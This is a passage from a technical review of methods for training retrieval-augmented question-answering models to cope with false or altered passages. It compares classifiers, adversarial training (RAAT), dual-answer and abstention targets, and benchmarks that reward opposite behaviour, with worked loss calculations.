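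With labelled true and altered passages, developers can train a model to tell them apart. Hong and colleagues did this with Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), an answering model that processes each passage separately and then combines the results to write an answer. They added a small classifier, which they call a discriminator, to label each passage as original or altered. The total loss has three parts:

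loss = answer loss + classification loss + contrastive loss

The answer loss rewards the correct answer, and the classification loss rewards correct labels. The contrastive loss compares the passages retrieved for the same question and rewards the model for separating the altered ones from the originals. Most passages are original, so without this loss the classifier could do well by labelling every passage as original.

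The researchers also inserted the classifier's labels into prompts for GPT-3.5, whose weights they couldn't change. The table gives exact match scores on 256 Natural Questions examples with passages from MacNoise:

| Altered passages | FiD | FiD with classifier | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 with classifier's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.5 | 62.5 | 50.4 | 51.2 |
| 15% | 50.8 | 52.0 | 28.5 | 37.1 |
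| 25% | 39.1 | 41.4 | 23.8 | 30.1 |
| 35% | 28.5 | 30.1 | 16.0 | 21.5 |

The classifier improved FiD's score on these passages by only 1.2 to 2.3 points, or three to six questions. It helped more against answer swaps, with gains of 4.1 to 5.8 points on 1,830 questions, and against rewritten passages for TriviaQA, with gains of 4.7 to 12.2 points. The paper doesn't make clear whether the ordinary FiD model was also trained on altered passages. If it wasn't, some of the gain may come from training on them rather than from the classifier.

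GPT-3.5 benefited more, probably because it was so poor at finding altered passages by itself. When asked to find them, it caught about half, but only 18% to 38% of the passages it flagged were altered, which is close to the result of flagging half the passages at random. The trained classifier was right about at least 96% of the passages it flagged and caught 63% to 69% of the altered ones. The altered passages it missed, about a third, still made GPT-3.5's answers worse. With 35% of passages altered, GPT-3.5 scored 21.5 with the classifier's labels and 32.0 with no retrieved passages at all.

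### Shortcuts

The classifier's accuracy is surprising because the underlying model, FiD, answered only 12.1% of the questions correctly without passages. The classifier also labels each passage separately, so it can't notice that one passage disagrees with the others. Recognising a falsehood may take less knowledge than recalling the right answer, but this can hardly explain the whole gap. The classifier probably relied largely on traces of how the researchers made the passages.

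When misleading passages are made by swapping answers, a model can learn to spot them by looking for mismatched names or dates. Machine-learning researchers call this a shortcut, meaning a pattern that gives the right result in the training data without the reasoning that the developers intended. Checking for mismatches is a sensible way to judge evidence up to a point, but a carefully written false passage would not contain them.

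Rewritten passages have fewer contradictions but may have a distinctive style. The MacNoise prompt calls for "a completely different style" from the original passage. Only the altered passages are rewritten, while the true ones keep Wikipedia's wording. The rewritten passages are about 16% longer on average. A model could therefore distinguish many true passages from false ones by style and length rather than by their claims.

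Pan and colleagues provide more direct evidence that style matters. They trained classifiers to separate machine-written false passages from human-written ones and measured them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false passage gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one. A score of 50% is no better than chance. The table compares classifiers trained on false passages of the same kind with one trained on other Wikipedia-style text by GPT-3:

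| Kind of false passage | Trained on the same kind | Trained on other machine-written text |
|---|---|---|
| New passage | 99.7% | 64.8% |
| Rewritten true passage | 91.4% | 50.7% |
| Restatement | 99.8% | 52.6% |

The classifiers seem to have learned patterns specific to one model responding to one kind of prompt. If they had learned to recognise machine writing in general, the scores in the right-hand column should be much higher. Rewritten passages were the hardest to detect, presumably because they keep much of the original human wording.

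The order of the passages can also reveal the answer. If a script always puts the false passage after the true one, a model can answer correctly by copying from the first passage. Hong and colleagues avoided this by altering search results chosen at random from anywhere in the list.

However, they trained a separate model for each share of altered passages and tested it at the same share. They argue that developers could estimate the real share by sampling the web. This might work for accidental errors, but an attacker can choose how many false passages to plant. The share also strongly affects answers. When Chen, Zhang and Choi swapped the answer in a quarter of the passages, their model gave the original answer 67% of the time, compared with 46% when they altered half and 22% when they altered three quarters. If false passages are always a minority in training, a model can do well by following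 the majority, and an attacker can exploit this by planting more passages.

### Testing for shortcuts

One test is to have a different language model write the test passages. Hong and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write the training passages and GPT-4 to write the test ones. This is better than using one model for both, but both models come from OpenAI and received essentially the same prompt, so the two sets may contain similar patterns.

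Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) made a larger change in *Beyond Semantic Relevance*. Their method, Counterfactual Risk Minimization, uses Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, to write the training data and OpenAI's GPT-4o to write the test data. Both models follow the same three templates, so a stricter test would change the instructions as well as the model. The method also bans words such as "actually" and "despite", which could signal a false claim. But it alters the user's question instead of the passages. The Beckham question might become "When Beckham left Manchester United for LA Galaxy, which club was he playing for?" The correct answer is still Real Madrid. Liu and colleagues use these questions to train a separate model that scores documents by how well they lead to the right answer despite the user's mistake. The experiment doesn't test whether an answering model can resist false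 passages, but using different models and banning revealing words would work for passages too.

Developers need edited true passages as controls to find out which shortcut a model has learned, because changing the writer doesn't show this. They could have a language model rewrite the Real Madrid passage using the prompt for false passages, changed only to tell it to keep the correct answer. A model that judges the evidence should accept the rewritten passage, whereas one that has learned to distrust rewritten text will reject it. NoiserBench comes close to this design, because Wu and colleagues have nearly identical ChatGPT prompts for evidence that supports correct and incorrect answers.

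Alias substitution is a simple control of the same kind. When Longpre and colleagues replaced an answer with another name for the same thing, their model switched to a third answer at least 15% of the time on questions it had previously answered correctly. Some of these were other variants of the correct name, which exact match counts as wrong, but others were real errors. An edit can therefore change a model's answer even when the passage remains true, and without this control, researchers could mistake the effect of the edit for the effect of the falsehood.

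Hong and colleagues trained their classifier on Natural Questions and found that it also helped on TriviaQA, which they take as evidence that it had not learned shortcuts. But they made the false TriviaQA passages with the same methods, so any traces of those methods would appear in both datasets. This test is less informative than their other experiment, in which the classifier needed training on both answer swaps and rewritten passages to handle both. That result suggests that much of what it learned was specific to each method.

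Developers can easily test for the remaining shortcuts by shuffling the passages and varying the share of false ones from none to all. When all the passages are false, they would need to decide whether the model should answer from memory or decline.

The hardest test to build would use misinformation written by people, such as debunked rumours and Wikipedia hoaxes. These don't come from the prompt that produced the training data, and their writers meant to convince readers. Researchers would have to match each one to a question and a verified answer, which is slower than running a script. Neither Fang and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues includes such a test, so their results apply only to the kinds of falsehood they generated.

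## Whether the model should follow or reject a false passage

A counterfactual passage becomes a training example only when developers pair it with a target, the answer that the model should learn to give. Researchers disagree about what this answer should be. Take the passage "Beckham left Manchester United for LA Galaxy in 2007" and the question of which club he played for immediately before LA Galaxy. Published methods imply four different targets:

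| Policy | Target |
|---|---|
| Follow the passage | Manchester United |
| Give the true answer | Real Madrid |
| Give both answers, labelled by source | Passage: Manchester United. Memory: Real Madrid. |
| Abstain or report a conflict | "Unknown" or "conflict" |

In *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) ask what a model should do when its memory and its passage disagree. The answer determines the training target. Suppose a model gives "Manchester United" a probability of 0.85 and "Real Madrid" a probability of 0.10. The loss is 0.16 if the target is Manchester United and 2.30 if it is Real Madrid. The first target slightly reinforces the model's preference for Manchester United, while the second pushes its weights in the opposite direction.

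### Following the passage

Longpre and colleagues worried that models ignore their passages and repeat memorised answers, which causes errors whenever the facts have changed. An altered passage is an easily made substitute for an updated one, because both contradict the model's memorised answer. They therefore used the swapped-in answer as the target.

They measured the problem with the memorization ratio. After swapping the answers in passages for questions that the model had got right, they counted how often it still gave the original answer and how often it gave the substitute:

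memorization ratio = original / (original + substitute)

If a model gives the original answer to 20 questions, the substitute to 60 and something else to 20, the ratio is 20/80, or 25%.

The researchers fine-tuned T5, a Google language model, on Natural Questions with one retrieved passage per question. For the new version, they added an altered copy of every retrieved passage that contained the answer, which made the training set 25% larger. The table shows the memorization ratio on altered passages and the exact match score on unaltered ones, before and after this addition:

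| Test questions | Memorization ratio (%) | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 29.5 → 2.6 | 70.9 → 64.9 |
| New questions, answers seen in training | 27.1 → 1.9 | 62.7 → 64.2 |
| New questions, answers not seen in training | 1.5 → 0.0 | 32.9 → 40.0 |
| News questions from another dataset | 9.3 → 0.6 | 21.4 → 25.8 |

The model got better at reading passages about unfamiliar facts, and its only loss was six points on the training questions, where memorised answers had been useful. But every unaltered passage in this test was a gold passage, so following it always helped. The near-zero ratios also mean that the model almost never gave the true answer when a passage was false. In a separate test with absurd substitutes, Longpre and colleagues note that a model may have good reason to doubt the passage.

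*Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (Li, Rawat and colleagues, 2022) limits this trust to passages that answer the question. The model should prefer a relevant passage to its memory and ignore an irrelevant one. For the counterfactual Beckham passage, the target would be "Manchester United (from context)". For the sentence about his England career, the target would be whatever the original model answers without a passage, followed by "(irrelevant context)". RetRobust uses the correct answer as the target when the passage is irrelevant, which can teach a model to guess. Using the model's own answer avoids this but trains the model to repeat its mistakes.

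The researchers tested this on questions that all five of their original models could answer from memory. After training, PaLM 540B, the largest of these Google models, adopted the false answer 24 times as often as a version fine-tuned with the correct answer as the target for every passage. It was also six times better at not copying an answer from on-topic passages that didn't contain one. The models showed little sign of absorbing the falsehoods they trained on. When asked the training questions again without passages, PaLM 540B gave the false answer 0.7% of the time, up from 0.6% before training. The largest increase in any of the five models was from 6.1% to 7.2%.

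Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, use preference tuning, in which each training example contains a preferred response and a rejected one. They took facts about well-known people and places from Wikidata, had GPT-4 write descriptions containing these facts, and then replaced the key names. The preferred response reasons from the altered description to the false answer. The rejected response gives the true answer, and the researchers call it "stubborn". The loss is:

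loss = −log σ( β · [ log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − log(p(l)/p₀(l)) ] )

Here w is the preferred response and l the rejected one, p is the model's current probability for a response, and p₀ is its probability before training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Suppose the correct answer is "Real Madrid" but the preferred response is "Manchester United". Training raises the probability of "Manchester United" from 0.2 to 0.8 and lowers that of "Real Madrid" from 0.6 to 0.1. With β = 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.04, even though the model has become less likely to answer correctly.

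The table shows results on questions that depend on one altered fact:

| Model | Followed the false passage (%) | Gave the true answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5 → 92.3 | 25.6 → 3.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.8 → 69.7 | 44.3 → 12.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3 → 78.6 | 40.5 → 11.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0 → 74.3 | 43.3 → 11.6 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses barely changed these scores, raising Qwen2-7B's from 24.0% to 24.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning worked well for Longpre and colleagues, so the failure here may be partly due to the setup. Bi and colleagues also tested the models on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and found little change. Because that test supplied no passages, the result shows that the models kept their knowledge but doesn't show whether they could use it to reject a false passage.

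*Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) continues in this direction with synthetic tasks and reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes rewarded responses more likely. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark, applies the same standard to each step of a model's reasoning. A step counts as unfaithful if it contradicts the supplied references or adds a claim they don't support, so a model that corrected a false reference would lose credit.

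Following the passage makes the most sense when an operator controls the documents and they are newer or more specific than the training data. An assistant that answers questions about a company's leave policy should use the current handbook, however unusual the rules look. The same goes for questions about a novel or a hypothetical case. In all these uses, someone else is responsible for what the documents contain. A model trained to follow passages will also repeat false claims it retrieves from the open web, where nobody has that responsibility.

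### Giving the true answer

Fang and colleagues keep the true answer as the target and always place a gold passage beside the altered one. They first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on gold passages alone. It had an F1 score of 80.31 when given only a gold passage and 73.08 when also given an altered one. With their adversarial training, the scores were 87.15 and 86.29, so the altered passage lowered the score by less than a point.

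*ATM* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) trains a model against fabricated passages, and its objective includes the same condition that the model should give the correct answer as long as the list contains the useful document, whatever else is in it. This condition matters because rejecting a false passage is a different task when no true passage is available.

If the gold passage is present, the model can compare it with the others. For example, one passage may give dates that fit the question, or three passages may agree and one doesn't. If there is only one true passage and one false one, their disagreement doesn't show which is wrong, so the model has to rely on something else, such as a detail that doesn't fit, facts it learned in training, or traces of how the researchers made the false passage. A high score in this setting doesn't show which of these it used.

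If the false passage is internally consistent and is the only one provided, the model can check it only against its parametric knowledge. If that knowledge includes Beckham's years at Real Madrid, the model can learn to prefer it to the passage. Otherwise, the model has no basis for the target answer and can reduce its loss only by memorising that answer or by relying less on passages in general, neither of which helps with the next question.

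Developers can at least separate these examples by asking the model each question without a passage. They could then pair a lone false passage with the true answer only where the model already answers correctly. For the other questions, they could add a gold passage or choose a different target. The GPT-3 filter that Yoran and colleagues used was a rougher version of this. Zhu and colleagues instead include questions without any document in their initial fine-tuning, which gives the model practice at recalling answers.

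This policy works well for open-web search, where several independent sources usually cover the same question and the user wants to know what is true. It works much less well for unpublished records, because the model has no relevant memory and often has only one document to read.

### Giving both answers

A third option avoids the choice by training the model to give two answers. Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *DisentQA*, fine-tuned the largest T5 model to produce one answer from the passage and one from memory. The memory target was always the original answer. The passage target depended on what the model read:

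- the original answer, for an original passage;
- the substitute, for an altered passage;
- "unanswerable", for an empty or random passage.

The table shows how often each answer matched its target on 1,365 Natural Questions examples:

| Passage | Passage answer (%) | Memory answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.10 | 74.87 |
| Altered | 84.91 | 44.69 |
| Random | 99.49 | 30.18 |
| Empty | 100.00 | 31.14 |

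An ordinary model, trained only on original passages, scored 79.34% on original passages and 66.81% on altered ones. The new training made the passage answer much more reliable when the passage contradicted memory, but lowered the score on original passages by about one point. A model trained on the same examples to give only the passage answer did equally well, scoring 84.98% on altered passages, so adding the memory answer did not make the passage answer worse.

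The memory answer is weaker, and was correct for fewer than half of the altered passages. Even that figure probably overstates what the model remembers, because an altered passage can still hint at the true answer. In one training example, the question is which country borders both Belarus and Romania. The altered passage says that Brazil borders Poland, Slovakia, Hungary and four other countries, a list that still points to Ukraine. Neeman and colleagues suggest that such hints may explain why the memory answer was better with altered passages than with none. Someone who forged a whole passage around the false answer would leave fewer hints.

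Many of the correct memory answers had also appeared as answers to other questions during fine-tuning. On questions whose answers had not appeared there, the memory answer was right only 12.72% of the time with an altered passage and 7.40% with no passage. The model can also repeat the passage's false answer as its memory answer. When an altered passage credited psychoanalysis to "Austrian neurologist Robert Remak" instead of Sigmund Freud, the model gave Remak as both the passage answer and the memory answer.

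Two labelled answers are useful to people who can investigate a disagreement, such as fact-checkers or developers looking for errors in a document collection. They are less useful to someone who wants a quick reply, because that person still has to settle the disagreement.

### Abstaining or reporting a conflict

A model can also decline to choose, by abstaining when a passage lacks the answer or reporting a conflict when two passages disagree. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of about 4,900 problems, tests both. In one example of a missing answer, the passage gives the number of people who drove alone in 2009 but has carpooling figures only for 2015. The question asks whether more people drove alone or carpooled in 2009, and the right response is "unknown".

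Neeman and colleagues also trained models to abstain. A single-answer model trained on original, empty and random passages learned to answer "unanswerable" when the passage was empty, but did so for only 27.69% of random passages. Adding altered passages to its training raised this to 99.34%. The altered passages rewarded taking the answer from the text, whereas previously the model could do well by recalling it. Random passages are easy to recognise, though, and the researchers acknowledge that on-topic distractors would be a harder test.

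A lone false passage is harder still, because it seems to contain everything the model needs. Longpre and colleagues compared how confident their model was when given the original and altered versions of each passage. On new questions with unfamiliar answers, it was more confident with the original in 64.1% of cases, where chance would give 50%. Among the cases where the model had adopted the false answer, the figure was only 52.0%, so a confidence threshold would have given almost no warning of these errors. Longpre and colleagues also object that abstaining merely replaces wrong answers with no answers.

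*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) requires a model to answer when the passage contains the key information and abstain when it doesn't. If the passage is insufficient, even a correct answer counts against the model, since it may have come from memory. RetRobust trains models to give such answers, so the two approaches would mark the same response in opposite ways.

A cautious model suits lawyers. *Thomson* (2026), a report on language models adapted by further training, uses only two of FaithEval's tasks, missing answers and conflicting documents. It connects the first to incomplete case materials and the second to contradictions in retrieved documents. A lawyer would rather know that two witness statements conflict than have the model confidently choose one. Reporting every conflict works poorly in systems that draw on thousands of web pages, because those pages contain some disagreement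 on almost any subject and the model would rarely answer.

### How the training mixture affects trust

The choice between following and rejecting a lone passage depends on how often passages are right. Let c be the probability that the passage supports the correct answer and m the probability that the model's memory contains it. If the two are independent:

P(only the passage is right) = c(1 − m)

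P(only memory is right) = m(1 − c)

The difference is c(1 − m) − m(1 − c) = c − m, so if the passage and memory disagree, following the passage is better exactly when c > m.

The table applies this to 1,000 questions with m = 0.6. The first column could describe a well-kept document collection, and the second a training set in which half the passages are false:

| Outcome | c = 0.95 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
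| Both right | 570 | 300 |
| Only the passage right | 380 | 200 |
| Only memory right | 30 | 300 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 200 |

In the well-kept collection, the passage and the model's memory disagree in 410 cases where one of them is right, and the passage is right in 380 of these, or 93%. In the training set, the passage is right in 200 of 500 such cases, or 40%. A model trained on that set with true answers as targets can lower its loss by answering from memory when the two disagree. If it always did the same with the well-kept collection, it would answer 600 questions correctly instead of 950.

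The results of the other policies also differ between the two columns. In the well-kept collection, a model that abstained at every disagreement would make at most 20 errors, compared with 50 for one that always followed the passage, but it would give up 380 correct answers. A model that gave both answers would include the correct one for 980 questions, but users would have to pick it out.

For a model with m = 0.6, training favours memory once more than 40% of lone passages are false. Prompts that also include a gold passage don't count towards this limit in the same way, because the model can succeed by finding the better passage. Developers who want many false passages in the training set could therefore put most of them beside gold ones, so that few appear alone. They could also give lone false passages less weight in the loss. If half the lone passages are false in training but only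 5% are false in use, a weight of 0.1 for false passages and 1.9 for true ones would make the training proportions match those in use.

The targets matter as much as the proportion of false passages. If the swapped-in answer is the target, the passage is "right" by definition, and more altered passages teach more trust. Distractors paired with the correct answer have the opposite effect, since the model can produce that answer only by looking past the text. Li and colleagues measured this without using any counterfactual passages in training. The table shows how often their models then followed a false passage:

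| Training data | PaLM 62B | T5 XXL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer as the target for every passage | 15% | 37% |
| Model's own answer as the target if the passage lacks the answer's words | 20% | 51% |
| Same, with a stricter check that the passage implies the answer | 33% | 54% |
| Same, without TriviaQA, whose passages are the least reliable | 52% | 69% |

The models relied more on the passages when the link between passage and target was cleaner, as the calculation predicts. The last step also removes a whole dataset, so cleaner data may not explain the whole increase. The first row closely resembles distractor mixing, which suggests that distractor mixing teaches models some resistance to false passages as a side effect. However, the models didn't learn to recognise falsehoods, so the same resistance could make them ignore true passages.

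The difference is always c − m, whether or not the errors are independent, because questions that memory and the passage both get right drop out of the comparison. Related errors do change the number of disagreements. Memory and passages often come from the same web pages, so an outdated fact can appear in both. In the extreme case where memory is right only when the passage is, the first column would have no questions that memory alone gets right, and no amount of training could use memory to correct a false passage.

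A bigger problem is that m and c vary between questions. Suppose m is 0.98 for famous facts and 0.22 for obscure ones, with equal numbers of each, so that the average is still 0.6. If c is 0.95 throughout, the model should trust its memory for famous facts and the passage for obscure ones. This would raise accuracy from 95% to 96.5%, provided the model could tell the two groups apart. *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) calls this kind of aim "situated faithfulness". An attacker can also bring c close to zero for one chosen question while barely changing the average for the collection.

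### Benchmarks that reward opposite behaviour

Tests also differ on whether a model should follow a false passage. FaithEval's third task uses passages that contradict common knowledge, such as the claim in the paper's title that the Moon is made of marshmallows. *aiXamine* (2025), a collection of safety tests that includes FaithEval, gives credit on this task for strictly following the false premise. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for fabricated answers, reports that models often revert to common knowledge on the task and treats this as a failure. Fang and colleagues instead score their models on their own benchmark, RAG-Bench, which gives credit only for the true answer.

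| What the model reads | FaithEval | ConFiQA (Bi and colleagues) | RAG-Bench | *RAGStress* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a false claim | False answer | False answer | Not tested | True answer |
| A true claim and a false one | "Conflict" | Not tested | True answer | True answer |

FaithEval and RAG-Bench contradict each other most directly in the bottom row. When one passage names Real Madrid and another names Valencia, the reply "conflict" is correct on FaithEval but scores zero on RAG-Bench. In the top row, a model that sticks to the truth when every article is false scores well on RAGStress but badly on ConFiQA.

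How models rank on ConFiQA depends on whether the false passage's answer or the true answer is scored as correct. Bi and colleagues report both kinds of answer for eight untrained models. On single-fact questions, Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023, followed the false passage most often (61.5%) and gave the true answer least often (25.6%). GPT-4o followed the passage least often (12.1%) and gave the true answer most often (56.7%). Bi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?*, warn of the same trade-off in training, where methods that make models more factual can make them less faithful to what they read.

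A single accuracy figure is of little use for judging how a model responds to false passages unless the benchmark rewards the behavior that the intended use requires. Researchers could avoid this problem by reporting how often a model gives the true answer, gives the false answer, abstains or reports a conflict, with separate figures for prompts with and without a gold passage. An operator could then use the same results to choose one model for a legal archive and another for web search.

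## Training on the worst of several noise types

After choosing the harmful passages and target answers, developers must decide how often to train the model on each kind of passage. RetRobust picks the kind at random. Fang and colleagues instead train on whichever kind the model currently handles worst, a method they call Retrieval-augmented Adaptive Adversarial Training (RAAT).

### Four versions of each question

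Each training question comes in four versions. One has only the gold passage, and the other three each add relevant, irrelevant or counterfactual noise. The relevant noise is the search result, other than the gold passage, that best matches the question. The irrelevant noise is a random search result from another question, and the counterfactual noise is a passage in which the correct answer has been swapped for a wrong one.

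The table shows the four versions of the Beckham question, with invented losses:

| Version | Added passage | Loss | Average token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold only | None | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Gold and irrelevant | The sentence about the Blackbird | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| Gold and relevant | The sentence about his England career | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Gold and counterfactual | "Beckham played for Valencia from 2003 to 2007 and then joined LA Galaxy." | 1.10 | 0.33 |

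The loss for each version is an average over the tokens of the correct answer, where a token is a word or part of a word:

L = −(1/|y|) Σ log p(yₜ | x′, y₍<ₜ₎)

Here x′ is one version of the question with its passages, y is the correct answer, |y| is its length in tokens, and yₜ is the token at position t. The model predicts each token from x′ and the correct tokens before it, written y₍<ₜ₎. If it gives "Real" a probability of 0.25 and then "Madrid" a probability of 0.44, the loss is (1.39 + 0.82)/2, or about 1.10.

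Dividing the loss by the answer's length keeps the differences between versions from growing with that length, which matters because a later step squares one of these differences. The division doesn't change which version has the largest loss, because all four have the same answer.

The overall objective is a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

min over θ of E[ max over v of L(θ, v(x), y) ]

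The maximisation picks the version v of question x with the largest loss. The expectation E averages these largest losses over the training questions, and training adjusts the model's weights θ to reduce the average. In the example, RAAT computes all four losses and selects 1.10, the loss for the counterfactual version. If the model gets better at handling the Valencia passage during training, the version with the England passage may come to have the largest loss, and RAAT will then select that one instead.

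### The penalty on uneven losses

Training only on the largest loss could make the model too specialised in one kind of noise. Fang and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the squared gap between the largest and smallest losses, with a weight of 0.1:

adaptive loss = L_max + 0.1 × (L_max − L_min)²

For the Beckham question, this gives 1.10 + 0.1 × 0.90² = 1.181. The penalty adds little to the total, but it changes the direction of training, as the derivatives show:

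- for the largest loss, 1 + 0.2 × (L_max − L_min) = 1.18;
- for the smallest loss, −0.2 × (L_max − L_min) = −0.18;
- for the two losses in between, 0.

These numbers are the weights on each version's gradient in the update. The counterfactual version gets slightly more weight than it would without the penalty. The gold-only version gets a negative weight, which pushes its loss up. On its own, this part of the update would make the model less likely to answer "Real Madrid" when it reads only the gold passage.

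The push often has no visible effect because the four versions share a gold passage and a target, so a change to the model that helps with one usually helps with the others. If an update lowers the largest and smallest losses at the same rate, the two weights combine to 1.18 − 0.18 = 1, and the penalty has no effect on that update. The penalty also weakens as the gap between the two losses shrinks.

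The push matters when improving the model on one version makes it worse on another. Suppose the model does well on the gold-only version because it copies any club it sees in a passage. To handle the Valencia passage, it has to copy more selectively, which may make it less confident when the gold passage is alone. The penalty supports this useful change, since the low loss on the gold-only version came partly from indiscriminate copying.

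The penalty could do harm when an altered passage happens to be true, like the one about the Buffalo Bills. The model's loss on that version may then stay high for good reason, and the only other way to close the gap is to raise its loss on the easy version. For example, a model with a loss of 1.10 on all four versions has an adaptive loss of 1.10, which is lower than 1.181. It is the better model by this measure, although it is worse on three versions and no better on the fourth.

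This risk is probably small at a weight of 0.1. At a weight of 1, the same losses would give gradient weights of 2.80 and −1.80, so the choice of weight matters. Fang and colleagues report no results for values other than 0.1.

### The noise classifier

RAAT also trains the model to recognise which version it is reading. Fang and colleagues add a linear layer, a simple set of weights that turns the model's internal state into a score for each of the four versions. A classification loss rewards a high score for the right one. The full loss is:

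RAAT loss = 2 × adaptive loss + 1 × classification loss

A classifier that gives four options equal probability has a loss of log 4, or 1.39. With this loss averaged over the four versions, the full loss in the example would be 2 × 1.181 + 1.39 = 3.75. The classification loss applies to all four versions at every step, including the two that the adaptive loss leaves out.

This classifier labels the whole prompt, whereas Hong and colleagues' classifier labels individual passages. It serves only as an extra training task, meant to make the answering model's internal state carry information about noise.

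To see whether it did, Fang and colleagues took the model's internal state at the last token of each prompt and plotted the states in two dimensions. After RAAT, prompts with counterfactual noise lay far from the other three kinds, which lay close together. Models trained on gold passages alone or with RetRobust showed no such clear separation. The RAAT-trained model had therefore learned the most important distinction, between prompts with a false passage and prompts without one.

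It is less certain which cues the model used to do this. All the false passages are answer swaps, and the method picks at random which of a question's two gold passages to alter. In some prompts, the false passage may therefore be a copy of the gold one with a single name changed. A model could easily learn to spot such near-identical pairs without judging which name is right.

### What each part contributes

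Fang and colleagues retrained the model without the penalty and then without the classifier. The table gives F1 on 3,000 test questions. The average also includes prompts with only a gold passage.

| Training | Irrelevant noise | Relevant noise | Counterfactual noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RAAT | 86.80 | 85.14 | 86.29 | 86.35 |
| Without the penalty | 83.92 | 84.69 | 87.02 | 85.63 |
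| Without the classifier | 86.45 | 84.69 | 85.54 | 85.86 |

Removing the classifier lowers the average by 0.49 points, with small losses in every column. Removing the penalty lowers the score by 2.88 points on irrelevant noise but raises it by 0.73 on counterfactual noise. This pattern fits Fang and colleagues' interpretation that the penalty protects the model against specialising in one kind of noise.

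The gradient weights don't explain it so neatly, though. The penalty puts extra weight on the hardest version, so removing it should, if anything, weaken the model against counterfactual passages. And if irrelevant noise usually gives one of the smaller losses, the penalty either leaves that version out or pushes its loss up. The penalty could have an indirect effect, such as keeping the model from becoming overconfident in general. The smaller differences could also be due to chance. With 3,000 questions and scores in this range, a single exact match score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, and the paper gives one result per variant. Only the fall on irrelevant noise is clearly too large for this sampling error to explain, and even that could vary from one training run to another.

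The penalty's upward push did not appear to hurt performance on the easiest version, since the score with only a gold passage was 0.28 points higher with the penalty than without it.

Fang and colleagues also counted which versions RAAT selected during training. The model went through 4,500 questions twice, updating its weights once per question, for 9,000 updates in total. RAAT mostly selected versions with relevant or counterfactual noise. Because it always selects the version with the largest loss, the count shows only that these two kinds were the hardest, which agrees with their earlier measurements on untrained models. They take it as a sign that the method favours the examples that improve robustness most, but it doesn't show that training on the hardest version teaches the most.

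The ablation also doesn't test the central idea, because every variant still selects the version with the largest loss. A useful control would keep the penalty and the classifier but choose the version at random. Another would draw relevant and counterfactual noise in the proportions that RAAT ended up selecting. If the second control performed as well as RAAT, developers could replace the selection with a fixed mixture. The nearest comparison in the paper is a model trained on all four versions of every question, which came within about two points of RAAT on average.

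### Relation to adversarial training

RAAT's objective has the same form as the one for image classifiers in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The set of possible changes to an image is continuous, so the researchers couldn't check them one by one. Instead, they searched for the worst one by taking repeated small steps in the direction that increases the loss. For each of five images, they restarted the search from 100,000 random points, and the resulting losses were all similar. This suggested that the search seldom missed a much worse input.

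RAAT needs no such search because it can find the true maximum by computing the loss for each of the four versions. Unless two losses tie, the gradient of the maximum is the gradient of the selected version's loss, so it is mathematically sound to ignore the other versions at that step.

The small set also limits what a low loss guarantees. In the image setting, a low worst-case loss on a picture guarantees that no permitted change to that picture will make the model misclassify it. With RAAT, the permitted changes for the Beckham question are only the three prepared passages, so a low loss on all four versions doesn't guarantee a correct answer when a passage names Juventus, or when two passages both name Valencia.

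### Relation to group robust optimisation

In group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the data come in known groups and training reduces the average loss of the worst group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write the objective as:

min over θ of max over g of E_g[ L(θ, x, y) ]

Here E_g is the average over the examples in group g. If each kind of noise is a group, this looks almost the same as RAAT, but the maximum and the average have changed places. Two questions with two kinds of noise show the difference:

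| | Relevant noise | Counterfactual noise |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on question A | 0.70 | 1.10 |
| Loss on question B | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Group DRO compares the two averages and trains on relevant noise, which has the higher average loss, 0.80. RAAT, ignoring its penalty, takes the worst version of each question and averages their losses, 1.10 and 0.90, to get 1.00. RAAT's figure is always at least as high as Group DRO's. Group DRO prepares a model for a change in the overall mixture, such as a document collection that comes to contain many more false passages. RAAT prepares it for an opponent who can choose the worst kind of noise for each question, though only from the prepared list.

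Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO can fail in large neural networks. One of their tasks was MultiNLI, in which a model decides whether two sentences agree, contradict each other or do neither. Words such as "never" are a misleading clue to contradiction, so the researchers grouped examples by their correct label and by whether they contained such words. When the models were trained until they fitted the training data almost perfectly, an ordinary model got 65.7% of the worst group right on new data, and a group DRO model got 66.4%. If every group's training loss is close to zero, it makes little difference which group has the highest loss. When the researchers stopped training early, the ordinary model scored 66.0% on the worst group and the group DRO model scored 77.7%, while its average accuracy was only 1.4 points lower than the ordinary model's.

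The same thing could happen to RAAT, because the passages stay the same throughout training. A model that trained for long enough could memorise the answers to all 4,500 questions. All four losses would then approach zero, and the selection and the penalty would stop having any effect. Two passes through the data are probably far too few for this to happen, but developers who train for longer should check the worst-case score on new questions.

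Sagawa and colleagues also compared group DRO with a simpler method that samples every group equally often, as a developer might mix noise types in equal shares. On MultiNLI, equal sampling classified 64.8% of the worst group correctly, compared with 77.7% for group DRO. The gap was 5.6 points on a task using photographs of faces and 3.4 points on one using photographs of birds. This is some evidence that adapting to the current losses can beat a fixed mixture, though none of the tasks involved retrieval.

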